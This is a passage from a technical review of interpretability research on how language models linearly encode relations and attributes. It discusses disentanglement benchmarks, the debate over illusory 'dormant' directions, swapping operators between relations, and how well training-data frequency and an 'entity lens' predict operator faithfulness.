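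Every supervised method had difficulty separating some pairs of attributes, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. Huang and colleagues interpret the difficult pairs as a sign of how the model structures its knowledge. But if an edit places Paris in Japan, it is reasonable to infer that people there speak Japanese. The edit could therefore have changed only the country, and later computation could have derived the language from it.

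Separation between attributes improved with depth. For the country directions that MDAS found, the Cause score was already fairly high at layer 8, but the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Edits at early layers may therefore be powerful partly because they change more than the intended attribute.

*MIB* (2025) applied the benchmark to two newer models, a Llama model and Gemma 2 2B, testing continent, country and language. In Gemma, copying the full vector failed to separate the attributes, while DAS began to isolate the country in the middle layers, at the last token of the city's name. *SAEBench* (2025) adapted the benchmark to rank sparse autoencoders, and *HyperDAS* (2025) used the same scores to evaluate a method that relies on a second neural network.

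Two studies show how much the set-up matters. To isolate language from the other five attributes in Llama 3.1 8B, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trained on five examples about language for every example about another attribute. A different ratio would change the balance between editing language and preserving the other attributes. Before making any edits, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compared the model's preferences among all the listed countries, continents and languages, and the correct continent came first for only 43.8% of the continent prompts. A failed edit is hard to interpret if the unedited model does not clearly favour the right answer.

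Neither Hernandez and colleagues nor Chanin and colleagues measured how their edits affected other attributes. The inverse operator should filter out some unrelated information, but an LRC for France still comes from French cities, where people mostly speak French. Edits could therefore get high causality scores for "located in country" even if they also change the language.

### The objection about dormant pathways

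Even an edit that changes only the intended answer may do so through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this with a tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The network turns an input $x$ into the vector $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output is also $x$. Only the third coordinate carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

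Running the network on 1 gives (1, 0, 1). Replacing this vector's position along the direction (1, 1, 0) with that of (5, 0, 5) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The edit activated the second coordinate because the two original vectors differ in the first. It didn't change the third coordinate, which normally determines the output by itself.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a bottle of milk, the model names Mary as the recipient. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for which of the two names came first. They did this inside an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the hidden state after the same layer. The table shows how far each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% removes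 it completely:

| What they copied | Inside the MLP | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the relevant later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore eliminates most of the effect, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In the hidden state, all three interventions work. Makelov and colleagues regard the hidden-state direction as genuine and recommend searching for directions in the hidden state, because every update at that position passes through it.

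They reproduced the MLP result for facts in GPT-2 XL. Changing a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the ignored part or copied the whole MLP vector. They also showed that methods that rewrite a fact by changing an MLP's weights can work through dormant pathways. So rewriting a fact successfully at some layer is not evidence that the model stores the fact there.

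### The reply and what remains of the objection

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a useful direction will often include a part that later weights ignore, because inputs naturally vary along such ignored directions.

To show that the test can reject a good direction, they applied it to the third coordinate of the tiny network. After they removed the part that does not affect the output, the edit kept only 20% of its effect. This figure depends on leaving the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its reduced length. Scaling it to length 1, as copying along a direction normally requires, restores the full effect. But scaling does the same for the supposedly illusory direction, whose remaining part points the same way. The tiny network has one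 output, so only one direction affects it, and the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones there. The test is more informative for an MLP in GPT-2, which has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce "Rome" and need not encode anything about locations in general. Wu and colleagues also point out that in the experiment on names, the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a steady shift of nearly half the preference matters, since several components could combine to change the answer.

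The negative result for the whole MLP is harder to dismiss. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two parts of the MLP could carry the information and cancel each other out, but they think this is unlikely, partly because they found an equally misleading direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

Tanyel and Ayvaz generalise the comparison with the whole vector. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two subjects' vectors and $w$ the gradient of the output, that is, the direction in which the output rises fastest. For small changes, copying along a direction $d$ of length 1 and copying the whole vector have the effects

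$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w \cdot \Delta$$

If $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, copying the whole vector has no effect, because the subjects do not differ in the second coordinate, the only one that matters. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of ½, which makes this a two-dimensional example of a dormant pathway. With $w = (1, 1)$, copying the component along the halfway direction has a larger effect (1.21) than copying the whole vector (1).

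In six small models, standard DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At the final hidden state of Llama 3.2 3B, it did so for all 100 test pairs about the languages of RAVEL's cities. This happens largely because the training objective keeps rewarding a stronger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole vector, most of the excess over that effect disappeared. Differences of class means, which involve no such training, had 0.88 times the effect of the whole vector.

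A direction is not necessarily wrong because editing it has a larger effect than replacing the whole vector. The hidden-state direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also has a larger effect (140.7% against 123.6%), while the misleading direction in their tiny network has exactly the same effect as the whole vector. The comparison measures how much of an effect the model could have produced with a real subject's vector at that point.

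### What a convincing edit would include

LRE and LRC edits act on hidden states, where Makelov and colleagues consider misleading directions less likely. However, these edits can move a vector further along a direction than any real subject's vector lies, whereas copying along a direction uses a value from an actual run. The inverse of an LRE also favours directions that affect the output, whether or not real subjects differ along them, so it could select dormant directions. An LRC that classifies new subjects well must have a component along which subjects differ, but a different component might be changing the output.

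A direct check would be to restrict the edit to directions along which real subject vectors vary. An edit that depends on a dormant direction should then fail. Makelov and colleagues went further for their hidden-state direction by identifying which attention heads write to it and which read from it. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend repeating the edit with the attention patterns held at their original values. In their experiments, holding the patterns fixed removed 58% of the amount by which the edit's effect exceeded that of copying the whole vector, but only about 10% of the effect of copying the whole vector.

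The edit should also be compared with replacing the complete subject vector at the same layers, which shows how much any edit there can achieve. Hernandez and colleagues included this test, but Chanin and colleagues did not, so an LRC's failures could be due to its direction or to the limits of editing the subject at all. A random edit of the same length would show how often simply damaging the vector counts as success. Researchers should choose the layer, rank and scale on one set of subjects and test on another, and should count an edit as successful only if the new answer ranks first in the whole vocabulary.

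Finally, the test should check whether the edit changes other attributes, preferably ones that do not follow from the edited one. RAVEL's Nobel laureates are better for this than its cities. A laureate's year of birth has little to do with their field, so if changing the field from physics to chemistry also changed the model's answer for the year of birth, that would suggest that the edit is flawed.

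## Evidence from applying one relation's operator to another

Researchers usually test an operator only on subjects of the relation it came from, which doesn't show how specific the operator is. An operator estimated from landmarks and their countries might encode where landmarks are, or it might return the country associated with any vector. Applying it to subjects of a different relation can help distinguish these possibilities. If the landmark operator maps the vector for sushi to Japan, it is not specific to landmarks or to location.

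### Swapping operators between relations

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues ran this test on every pair of relations. They took one linear operator per relation, applied it to the subjects of all the relations, and recorded the scores in a matrix:

$$F_{j,l} = \text{share of relation } l\text{'s subjects for which operator } j \text{ gives the right first token}$$

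The diagonal holds each operator's score on its own relation. Off-diagonal scores should be close to zero if each operator is specific to its relation. If operators instead extract broad properties, relations that share a property should form blocks of high scores.

This study counts only the true object's token as correct, so facts that GPT-J never learned count as errors. This is one reason derivative-based operators averaged only 0.41 here, compared with 0.59 for Hernandez and colleagues, who tested only facts that GPT-J gets right. Another may be that the formula Christ and colleagues give omits the scaling factor $\beta$.

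On the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues, most operators did best on their own relation, although several scored above 0.7 on another one. This is weak evidence for specific operators, because few of the 47 relations have a property in common. Christ and colleagues therefore assembled 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. The main groups came out as follows:

| Group | Examples | Same possible answers? | Do operators swap? |
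|---|---|---|---|
| Country | landmark in country, country where a language is spoken | Yes | Yes |
| Gender of roles | occupations, university degrees, character traits | Yes | Yes |
| Gender of named people | authors, athletes, actors | Yes | Yes, but not with roles |
| Antonyms | adjectives, nouns, adverbs | Mostly not | Yes |
| Copying | theorem and mathematician, chip and manufacturer | No | Yes |
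| Age | young of an animal, age at death, typical age in an occupation | No | No |

Within the role group, each operator scored about 0.65 on the subjects of the others, and the operator for occupations did better on character traits than the traits' own operator. The operators for the inside and outside colours of fruit could also be swapped without lowering the scores, though both scored only about 0.3. Scores fell to zero between groups with nothing in common. The same blocks appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

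Christ and colleagues conclude that linear operators mainly extract properties. On this view, the landmark operator computes "country of X" for any kind of X, so an LRC for France made from landmarks should also identify French dishes and surnames.

### Shared answers, frequent answers and copying

The country relations all have country names as answers, so an operator from any of them favours country names. This may be enough for a swap to succeed if the vector for sushi already favours Japan. But shared answers cannot explain the whole pattern. Antonym operators can be swapped between nouns and adjectives, even though the two rarely share opposites. Swaps between the two gender groups fail, although "man" and "woman" are the only answers in both.

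The split between the gender groups also fits poorly with the property reading, which would predict the single gender block that Christ and colleagues expected. The property an operator extracts must be narrower than its everyday name suggests, and seems to depend on the kind of subject. This makes sense for gender, since an actor's gender is a fact about a person and an occupation's gender is a stereotype.

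Mehri and Schütze provide separate evidence that subject vectors group entities independently of the answer word. Models that learned the answer "crab" for some European places extended it to others. Linear readability predicted this generalization about equally well when words from thirteen other categories replaced the animal names. Models can therefore use the grouping for new answers, although the experiment did not involve relation operators.

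Frequent answers are a bigger problem for the gender results. An operator that always returned "man" would score at least 50% on every relation where most answers are "man", without extracting anything from the subject. The role relations have 19 to 38 subjects each, so the difference between 50% and 65% is only three to six subjects. Rohweder and colleagues similarly note that an operator tested on its own relation can be faithful by elimination when there are few possible answers. For swapped operators, the natural control is the score from always giving the most common answer in each column of the matrix. Christ and colleagues use that baseline for their trained networks but not for the swaps.

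The country block is less open to this objection because there are many more countries than genders. A constant answer would usually be wrong.

Copying fully explains another block. A theorem's name often contains the mathematician's name, and a chip's name often contains the manufacturer's. An operator that returns part of the subject's name therefore works for both relations, even though theorems and chips have no interesting property in common. Christ and colleagues included these relations for that reason and labelled the block "identity".

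An operator can also copy its input without being built to do so. The operator for a word's first letter works on superlatives, probably because "strongest" can begin with the same token as "strong". This explanation requires the operator to return the adjective's own token, not just the letter "s". A high off-diagonal score can therefore reflect spelling or tokenization, and is evidence of a shared property only after a check for such overlaps.

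### Forty-seven matrices in one small network

If operators overlap, it should be possible to store them together in less space. For GPT-J, 47 separate matrices take about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, a set of small arrays that together generate a matrix for each relation. In the simpler of their two designs, the matrix for relation $R$ is

$$W_R = A\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{R,k}\,T_k\right)B^\top$$

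$B^\top$ reduces the subject vector to a short list of numbers, the small matrices $T_k$ transform that list, and $A$ expands the result into an object vector. All relations share $A$, $B$ and the $T_k$, so their operators differ only in the $K$ weights $c_{R,k}$ that mix the $T_k$. The network computes these weights from an embedding of the relation. With lists of 100 numbers and $K = 6$, two of the sizes that Christ and colleagues tried, the network has about 904,000 parameters.

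They trained such networks on the true answers and left the language model unchanged. Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the operators estimated from derivatives, which contain 788 million numbers, and higher than low-rank matrices trained separately for each relation.

The saving is real, but the comparison with derivative-based operators is uneven because those operators used eight examples per relation, while the networks were tested on the same facts they were trained on. When Christ and colleagues held out a quarter of the facts, a network did at least as well as always giving the most common answer on 34 of the 47 relations. On the larger collection, its average was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for that baseline. Much of the networks' accuracy therefore seems to come from memorizing individual facts.

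The low-rank baseline is also at a disadvantage when parameters are scarce. Forty-seven separate rank-2 matrices take 770,000 parameters, so a budget of one million does not allow a higher rank, whereas the shared network can give each relation a rank-100 matrix. Sharing $A$ and $B$ saves parameters even between unrelated relations, because they all map the same kind of hidden state to the same vocabulary.

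Compressibility is therefore poor evidence that operators extract shared properties. The operators for the original 47 relations compress well even though they rarely work on each other's relations, and Christ and colleagues infer that the networks use some regularity beyond overlap in meaning.

### Operators for unseen relations

A network that turns a relation's embedding into an operator can also produce operators for relations outside its training set. Christ and colleagues held out 20 of the 79 relations. The network did better than guessing the most common answer on 15 of them, and better than the relation's own derivative-based operator on 12. However, it did well only when the training set contained a relation so similar that the two relations' operators were interchangeable. It failed on more distant relations, and adding a nonlinear step to process the relation's embedding did not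 help substantially.

Arithmetic gave a very different result. The researchers made 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", each with 101 to 201 numbers as subjects. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 0.992 on the training relations and 0.96 on relations left out of training.

These operators cannot be extracting one property that all the relations share. "Plus 6" and "plus 7" have nearly the same subjects and answers, yet an operator that gave 19 for 13 in both cases would be wrong for "plus 7". The relation's embedding has to select the right operator. When Christ and colleagues replaced these embeddings with random ones, the network could still memorize its training facts but did drastically worse on new pairs.

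A linear operator can thus be specific to a relation, at least where relations form a regular series. The data include every addend from 0 to 19, so when a random split holds out "plus 6", the training set usually contains "plus 5" or "plus 7", and the network can interpolate. "Capital of" and "chief executive of" have no such neighbours. The networks also learned from correct answers, so their success shows what a linear map can compute from GPT-J's number vectors, but not whether GPT-J adds numbers that way.

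### Neurons that respond to one relation

A model gives different answers to different questions about the same subject, so it must distinguish relations somewhere, even if operators on subject vectors are often unspecific. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for this distinction in Llama 2's MLPs. For each of 12 relations, they selected the 3,000 neurons whose activity best separated prompts about that relation from other prompts. Switching these neurons off lowered accuracy on most relations, including on facts about entities not used in the selection. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

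The sets of neurons selected for different relations overlap in much the same way as the operators. The 7B model has 835,584 such neurons, so two random sets of 3,000 would share about 11. The sets for a person's occupation and position in a sport share 297, and those for fathers and mothers share 2,053, although the last two relations also have many subjects in common. Relations with the same type of subject or object also tend to have overlapping sets. Switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport hurt answers about the athlete's position, but switching off the position neurons did not hurt answers about the sport.

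These results are compatible with unspecific operators because an operator receives only the subject vector, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over the whole prompt, including the words that express the relation. A neuron that responds to the word "CEO" would count as relation-specific, and switching it off could stop the model from processing the question without affecting anything stored about the company.

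### The same relation in different hierarchies

Christ and colleagues asked whether relations with different names have the same operator, while Sakata and colleagues asked whether one operator works everywhere for "is a" and "part of". Their data are trees of research topics, people, organizations, organisms and places (for example, from Osaka to Japan and Eastern Asia). Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had studied such hierarchies in the unembedding, where each concept has to be a single token.

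Sakata and colleagues built LRCs with a separate operator for each level of each tree and tested them on branches that had not supplied examples for the operator. An edit succeeds if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, with multiple-choice prompts, the results were:

| Domain | Accuracy: LRC | Accuracy: SVM | Edits: LRC | Edits: SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
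| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The support vector machine (SVM) performed worse even though its training data included part of the test data. It needed this overlap because it cannot predict a parent that is absent from its training data. The edits changed the parent of Silvassa, a city in India, to Japan, but failed to change LeBron James to a tennis player.

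Edits to Qwen3 14B had unusually low success rates, which depend at least partly on the prompt and the method. When the prompt consisted of multiple-choice questions, edits succeeded only 28% of the time for people and 12% for organisms. With plain statements, such as "Osaka is part of", those rates rose to 78% and 47%. This increase casts doubt on Sakata and colleagues' suggestion that the model may not encode the relevant information linearly. With either prompt, edits using simple class means also worked slightly better than LRC edits for places and organisms in this model.

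### Reading transfers better than editing

The inverse of an operator estimated from people can also produce an LRC for Japan when applied to Japan's object vector. Sakata and colleagues tried this for all pairs of domains. Accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs, but edits succeeded much less often, and for some pairs almost never. They conclude that the cues for reading a hierarchy are partly common to all domains, while the features that influence the model's predictions are specific to each.

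Some of this contrast could arise because the object vector for Japan still comes from the right domain and may resemble the vectors of Japanese cities regardless of the operator. Scoring cities by their similarity to the object vector, with no operator or with a random matrix of the same rank, would show how much of the accuracy this resemblance accounts for.

The constant could also weaken the edits by making the directions nearly parallel. Suppose the correct operator gives (1, 0, 0) for Japan and (0, 1, 0) for China, and the constant from another domain adds 5 to the third coordinate of both. This doesn't change which country scores higher for any city, because the constant adds the same amount to both scores. But after scaling to length 1, the difference between the two directions shrinks from 1.41 to 0.28, so an edit is only a fifth as large. Edits of equal length would rule this out,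 but Sakata and colleagues do not report any.

A comparison of the matrices avoids the second problem because it leaves out the constants. Sakata and colleagues took the $r$ strongest input directions of two operators, as the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$, and computed

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\,\|V_A^\top V_B\|_F^2$$

that is, the sum of the squared entries of $V_A^\top V_B$ divided by $r$. The result is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same subspace. For random subspaces it averages $r$ divided by the number of coordinates, about 0.04 with the rank of 160 chosen for Llama. Overlap was consistently lower between domains than within one. This supports separate subspaces, with the qualification that an averaged derivative describes the model near the subjects used to estimate it. Derivatives taken at people may differ from those taken at cities even if the two domains store their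 hierarchies alike.

Although the subspaces differ, Sakata and colleagues report that concepts are arranged similarly within them. They treated each domain's LRCs as a cloud of points and compared the clouds using persistent homology, which records how clusters merge and loops form as one connects points at growing distances. The resulting distances between domains were typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a domain and nouns from ordinary text.

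The ordinary nouns are not a close enough control. Their vectors came straight from the model, whereas the LRCs had gone through a truncated inverse, averaging and scaling to length 1. Any set of LRCs might look alike after this treatment. LRCs for a relation without a hierarchy, such as musicians and their instruments, would be a better comparison. Plots in which concepts separate by their level in the tree have a similar problem, since each level has its own operator and constant, and these alone could separate the levels.

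### What the swaps imply for attribute probes

*言語モデルに線形に内在する階層的概念* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026), an earlier conference paper in Japanese, also moved operators between levels of the same tree in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy at the top level again hardly depended on where the operator came from, while edits usually worked best with the operator for their own level. So even among places, "part of" does not correspond to one operator, since the kind of answer changes between city to country and country to region although the relation is the same.

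This agrees with the country block of Christ and colleagues, where the relations differ but the kind of answer is the same. In both studies, the types of subject and answer are a better guide to which operators are interchangeable than the relation's name, though the antonyms and the arithmetic relations are exceptions. The studies differ in what they establish about the model's use of the information, because Christ and colleagues only read answers from vectors. Reading transferred better than editing for Sakata and colleagues, so two operators that are interchangeable for reading answers may still involve different directions when the model answers a question. Using the landmark operator to change the country of a dish would test this.

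An LRC for "located in country: France" may therefore detect an association with France instead of a location. The way an LRC is built makes this more likely, because the operator's constant shifts the directions for all countries in the same way and barely helps distinguish them. That constant may contain much of the information specific to the relation, as Rohweder and colleagues found for capitals and largest cities. Supervised probes trained only on cities have the same ambiguity.

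Testing on held-out cities cannot resolve this, just as it could not separate country from language. Subjects for which two relations have different answers are more informative. Marie Curie was born in Poland and worked mainly in France, so a probe for "born in" should predict Poland and a probe for "worked in" should predict France. If both probes predicted the same country for many such people, high accuracy on ordinary cases would be evidence that the vectors associate people with countries, but not that they store where someone was born.

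## Evidence from training data and from differences between relations

In both GPT-J and OLMo 3 7B, LREs usually reproduce the model's answer for capitals but rarely for people's fathers. Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain this difference, because GPT-J correctly names about 200 of the fathers in the dataset.

Researchers have proposed three explanations. Text may mention countries together with their capitals far more often than people together with their fathers. A model may associate a country with its capital regardless of the question, a tendency Rohweder and colleagues call salience. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that there may be too many possible fathers to encode linearly.

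### Counting subjects and objects in the training text

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested the frequency explanation in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They used GPT-J and two earlier OLMo models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters), whose training text is public. For OLMo, they searched about 2 trillion tokens for the roughly 10,000 subjects and objects in Hernandez and colleagues' factual relations. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. This is only a proxy for how often the text states the fact, since an article can mention two people without saying that one is the other's father.

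The developers of OLMo also published the order of the training text and copies of the models saved during training, so Merullo and colleagues could compare counts and operators at eight points, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They judged operators by causality score because early in training a model often gives the same answer for many subjects, and an operator can match that answer without any information about the subject.

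The average number of subject-object co-occurrences in a relation correlated with the causality score at 0.82. The correlations were lower for the frequency of subjects alone (0.66) and objects alone (0.59). The average causality score exceeded 0.9 once subjects and objects co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. Three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on model size.

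Co-occurrence counts can only grow during training, and models improve at most tasks over the same period, so some correlation across checkpoints would appear whatever the cause. Comparing different relations at a given point in training gives better evidence. Relations with high counts tended to have good operators by 41 billion tokens, while the relation between stars and their constellations, whose subjects and objects co-occurred about 21 times on average, reached a causality score of only 44% by the end of training.

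OLMo 7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples, possibly because many star names contain an abbreviation of the constellation, such as "rho01 Cnc" for a star in Cancer. Accuracy was also much higher than causality for products and their makers. For foods and their countries, the operator's causality at one checkpoint was 65%, higher than the model's accuracy of 42%. In the final model, the two scores differed by 11 points on average.

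Frequency also affects whether a model can recall a fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency strongly predicts correct recall in OLMo, even at early checkpoints. Part of the link between frequency and operators may therefore exist because models learn frequent facts better. *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of entities instead of matching text strings, found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets.

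### Estimating frequencies from operators

If operators depend on frequency, we should be able to use them to estimate how often a name appeared in the training text. This would be useful for models whose developers keep that text secret. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate frequencies from an operator's faithfulness, its causality, and the probability of the right answer. They compared it with a version that used only the language model's answers and their probabilities.

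They then trained the forest on one model and tested it on another, using relations it had not seen. An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten:

| Estimated count | Tested on | With operator scores | Without | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo 7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject with object | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
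| Subject with object | OLMo 7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The standard deviations are between 7 and 17 points, so only the top row shows a clear advantage. Individual estimates can be far off. For example, the forest estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The true number was 27,094.

Surprisingly, operators are more informative about objects than about co-occurrences, even though co-occurrences correlated more strongly with causality. Merullo and colleagues point out that co-occurrence counts cluster closely around their average, so it is hard to predict them more accurately than by always guessing the average.

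### From the Jacobian lens to the entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues approached the question from the other end. Instead of counting words in the training text, they looked at what the subject vector makes the model likely to say before anyone asks about a relation. They adapted the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced. For each layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, the tool computes one matrix:

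$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right]$$

The matrix $J_l$ gives the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change in a hidden state at position $t$ on the final hidden states at that position and all later ones. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_l$ and applying the unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens. The derivative for a single prompt mixes what a vector generally makes the model output with how the model uses it in that prompt, and averaging is meant to isolate the general part. The lists consist of single tokens, and in roughly the first third of the layers they are mostly uninterpretable.

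Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain when such an average is a good linear map. If the hidden states $h$ follow a Gaussian distribution and $y = f(h)$ is the output, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope that a linear regression would find with unlimited data. The two sides can differ when the inputs are not Gaussian, and no linear map can capture the curvature of $f$. In Qwen3 8B, both errors grew with distance from the output, which may explain why the lens fails in early layers. By the same reasoning, an LRE's averaged derivative could miss a linear map that a regression would find if the subject vectors form clusters, as cities might by country, because clustered vectors are not Gaussian.

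For their entity lens, Rohweder and colleagues replaced the varied prompts with a single neutral one, "{} is known for", where the braces stand for the entity's name. They computed the derivatives $J_i$ at eight reference entities of the same type, such as eight other countries. There are two versions:

$$\text{simple: } \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i s \qquad\qquad \text{contrastive: } \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i (s - s_i)$$

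The contrastive version omits the average output for the reference entities from their form of the LRE. This leaves only one term, so $\beta$ is not needed. Subtracting the reference vectors removes what the entities have in common, so the lens for Russia should favour "Kremlin" over "Europe".

The subtraction can also remove the answer. Among 61 French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when none of the eight reference people spoke French and 665 when all of them did. With the simple version, the median rank stayed between 55 and 82.

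To score a relation, the researchers ask the model the relation's question, note its top answer, and look up the rank of that answer in the output of the entity lens. The score is

$$A = -\,\text{median}\,\log_{10}(\text{rank})$$

With the contrastive version in OLMo 3 7B, the score is −0.85 for capitals, which corresponds to a median rank of about 7. The median rank is about 5,000 for fathers and 30,000 for company CEOs.

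### How well the entity lens predicts faithfulness

Across 28 relations whose subjects are named entities, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the LRE in OLMo 3 7B. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test on six other models, and compared the lens with applying the unembedding directly to the subject vector:

| Model | Contrastive lens | Simple lens | Unembedding alone |
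|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

In Qwen3 8B, Mistral and GPT-J, the unembedding did about as well as the lens or better, so the lens is not always the best way to measure salience. This result is still consistent with the idea of salience, since an answer that ranks high without any derivatives is also prominent in the subject vector.

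The correlation also depends on the prompt. In Qwen3 8B it was only 0.34 with the original wording, and the researchers raised it to 0.66 by putting a line break before the name. They suspected that the model's unusually large hidden states at the start of a text were distorting the result. Their other prompts support this, since the four that began with the name gave 0.24–0.43 and the four with something before it gave 0.66–0.73. However, they chose the line break after seeing a poor result, which makes the later figures for Qwen3 8B less convincing as a test.

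The result for OLMo 3 held under several controls. The correlation rose to 0.78 after the researchers controlled for the average number of subjects per object and for how probable the answer tokens are in general. When they left out one type of entity at a time, such as all relations about people, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.80.

Word counts in OLMo 3's training documents predicted faithfulness less well, with correlations of 0.57 for object frequency, 0.46 for co-occurrence and 0.14 for subject frequency. These figures are compatible with the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found, which concerns causality instead of faithfulness and a different set of relations. The correlations are also imprecise. With 28 independent relations, the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.87 for a correlation of 0.74 and roughly 0.25 to 0.78 for one of 0.57.

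I think Rohweder and colleagues go too far in concluding that linear decodability is largely a property of the subject's representation and not of the relation. The lens does not use the relation, but the score depends on it, because the score is based on the rank of that relation's answer. Countries have a faithful operator for capitals (88%) and a much poorer one for currencies (40%), and the median rank of the answer in the lens is about 7 for capitals and 30,000 for currencies. How strongly a country's vector favours a particular kind of answer therefore depends on the relation as well as the subject.

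### Combining the constant of one relation with the matrix of another

Rohweder and colleagues tested what the subject term $\beta W s$ and the constant $b$ of an LRE each contribute by exchanging the subject terms of two relations. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, so that one answer could not be right for both relations, and 24 athletes with a sport and a playing position. The table shows how many answers were right:

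| Relation | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Entity lens as subject term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country, capital | 12 of 22 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| country, largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| athlete, position | 19 of 24 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| athlete, sport | 22 of 24 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The constant for capitals thus gives as many correct capitals with the subject term for largest cities as with its own. The constant must contain much of what distinguishes the two relations, although the drop from 12 to 8 for largest cities shows that the matrix contains some of it. Not every subject term for countries works as well, since one from the relation between countries and currencies produced only 6 capitals.

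The constant is the same for every country, so it cannot pick out Canberra for Australia and Ottawa for Canada. Plausibly, it raises the scores of capitals in general, while the subject term raises the scores of words connected with the country. This would resemble LRCos, which combines a probe for capitals with similarity to the country.

If that is right, it may explain why fathers are harder. A constant can favour the names of capitals as a class, but fathers have little in common beyond having men's names, so the subject term would have to identify the individual almost alone. Exchanging terms between fathers and mothers would otherwise be a good test, because both relations have people as answers and they share 748 subjects, but their operators almost never produce the right name, so there are too few correct answers to see whether the exchange preserves them.

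The operator produced the correct capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 that the researchers added, which appear less often in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco, it produced "Paris". The model produced the correct capital for all 22, so rarity seems to affect the operator even when the model recalls the fact.

### Measurement faults

Salience poorly predicts which facts within a relation an operator gets right, although it should predict them if it determines whether the operator works. Within a relation, the rank of an answer in the entity lens and its rank in the LRE had a median correlation of 0.24, with a range of −0.40 to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues attribute much of the weak correlation to faults in the dataset and the scoring.

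The lowest value is for the relation between people and their universities, where an operator can score well just by producing "University". Faithfulness for this relation was 59%, about 26 points higher than predicted from the lens score. Names of mothers (61%) and fathers (58%) in the dataset share first tokens even more often than universities do, but the operators for those relations rarely produce even the right first token.

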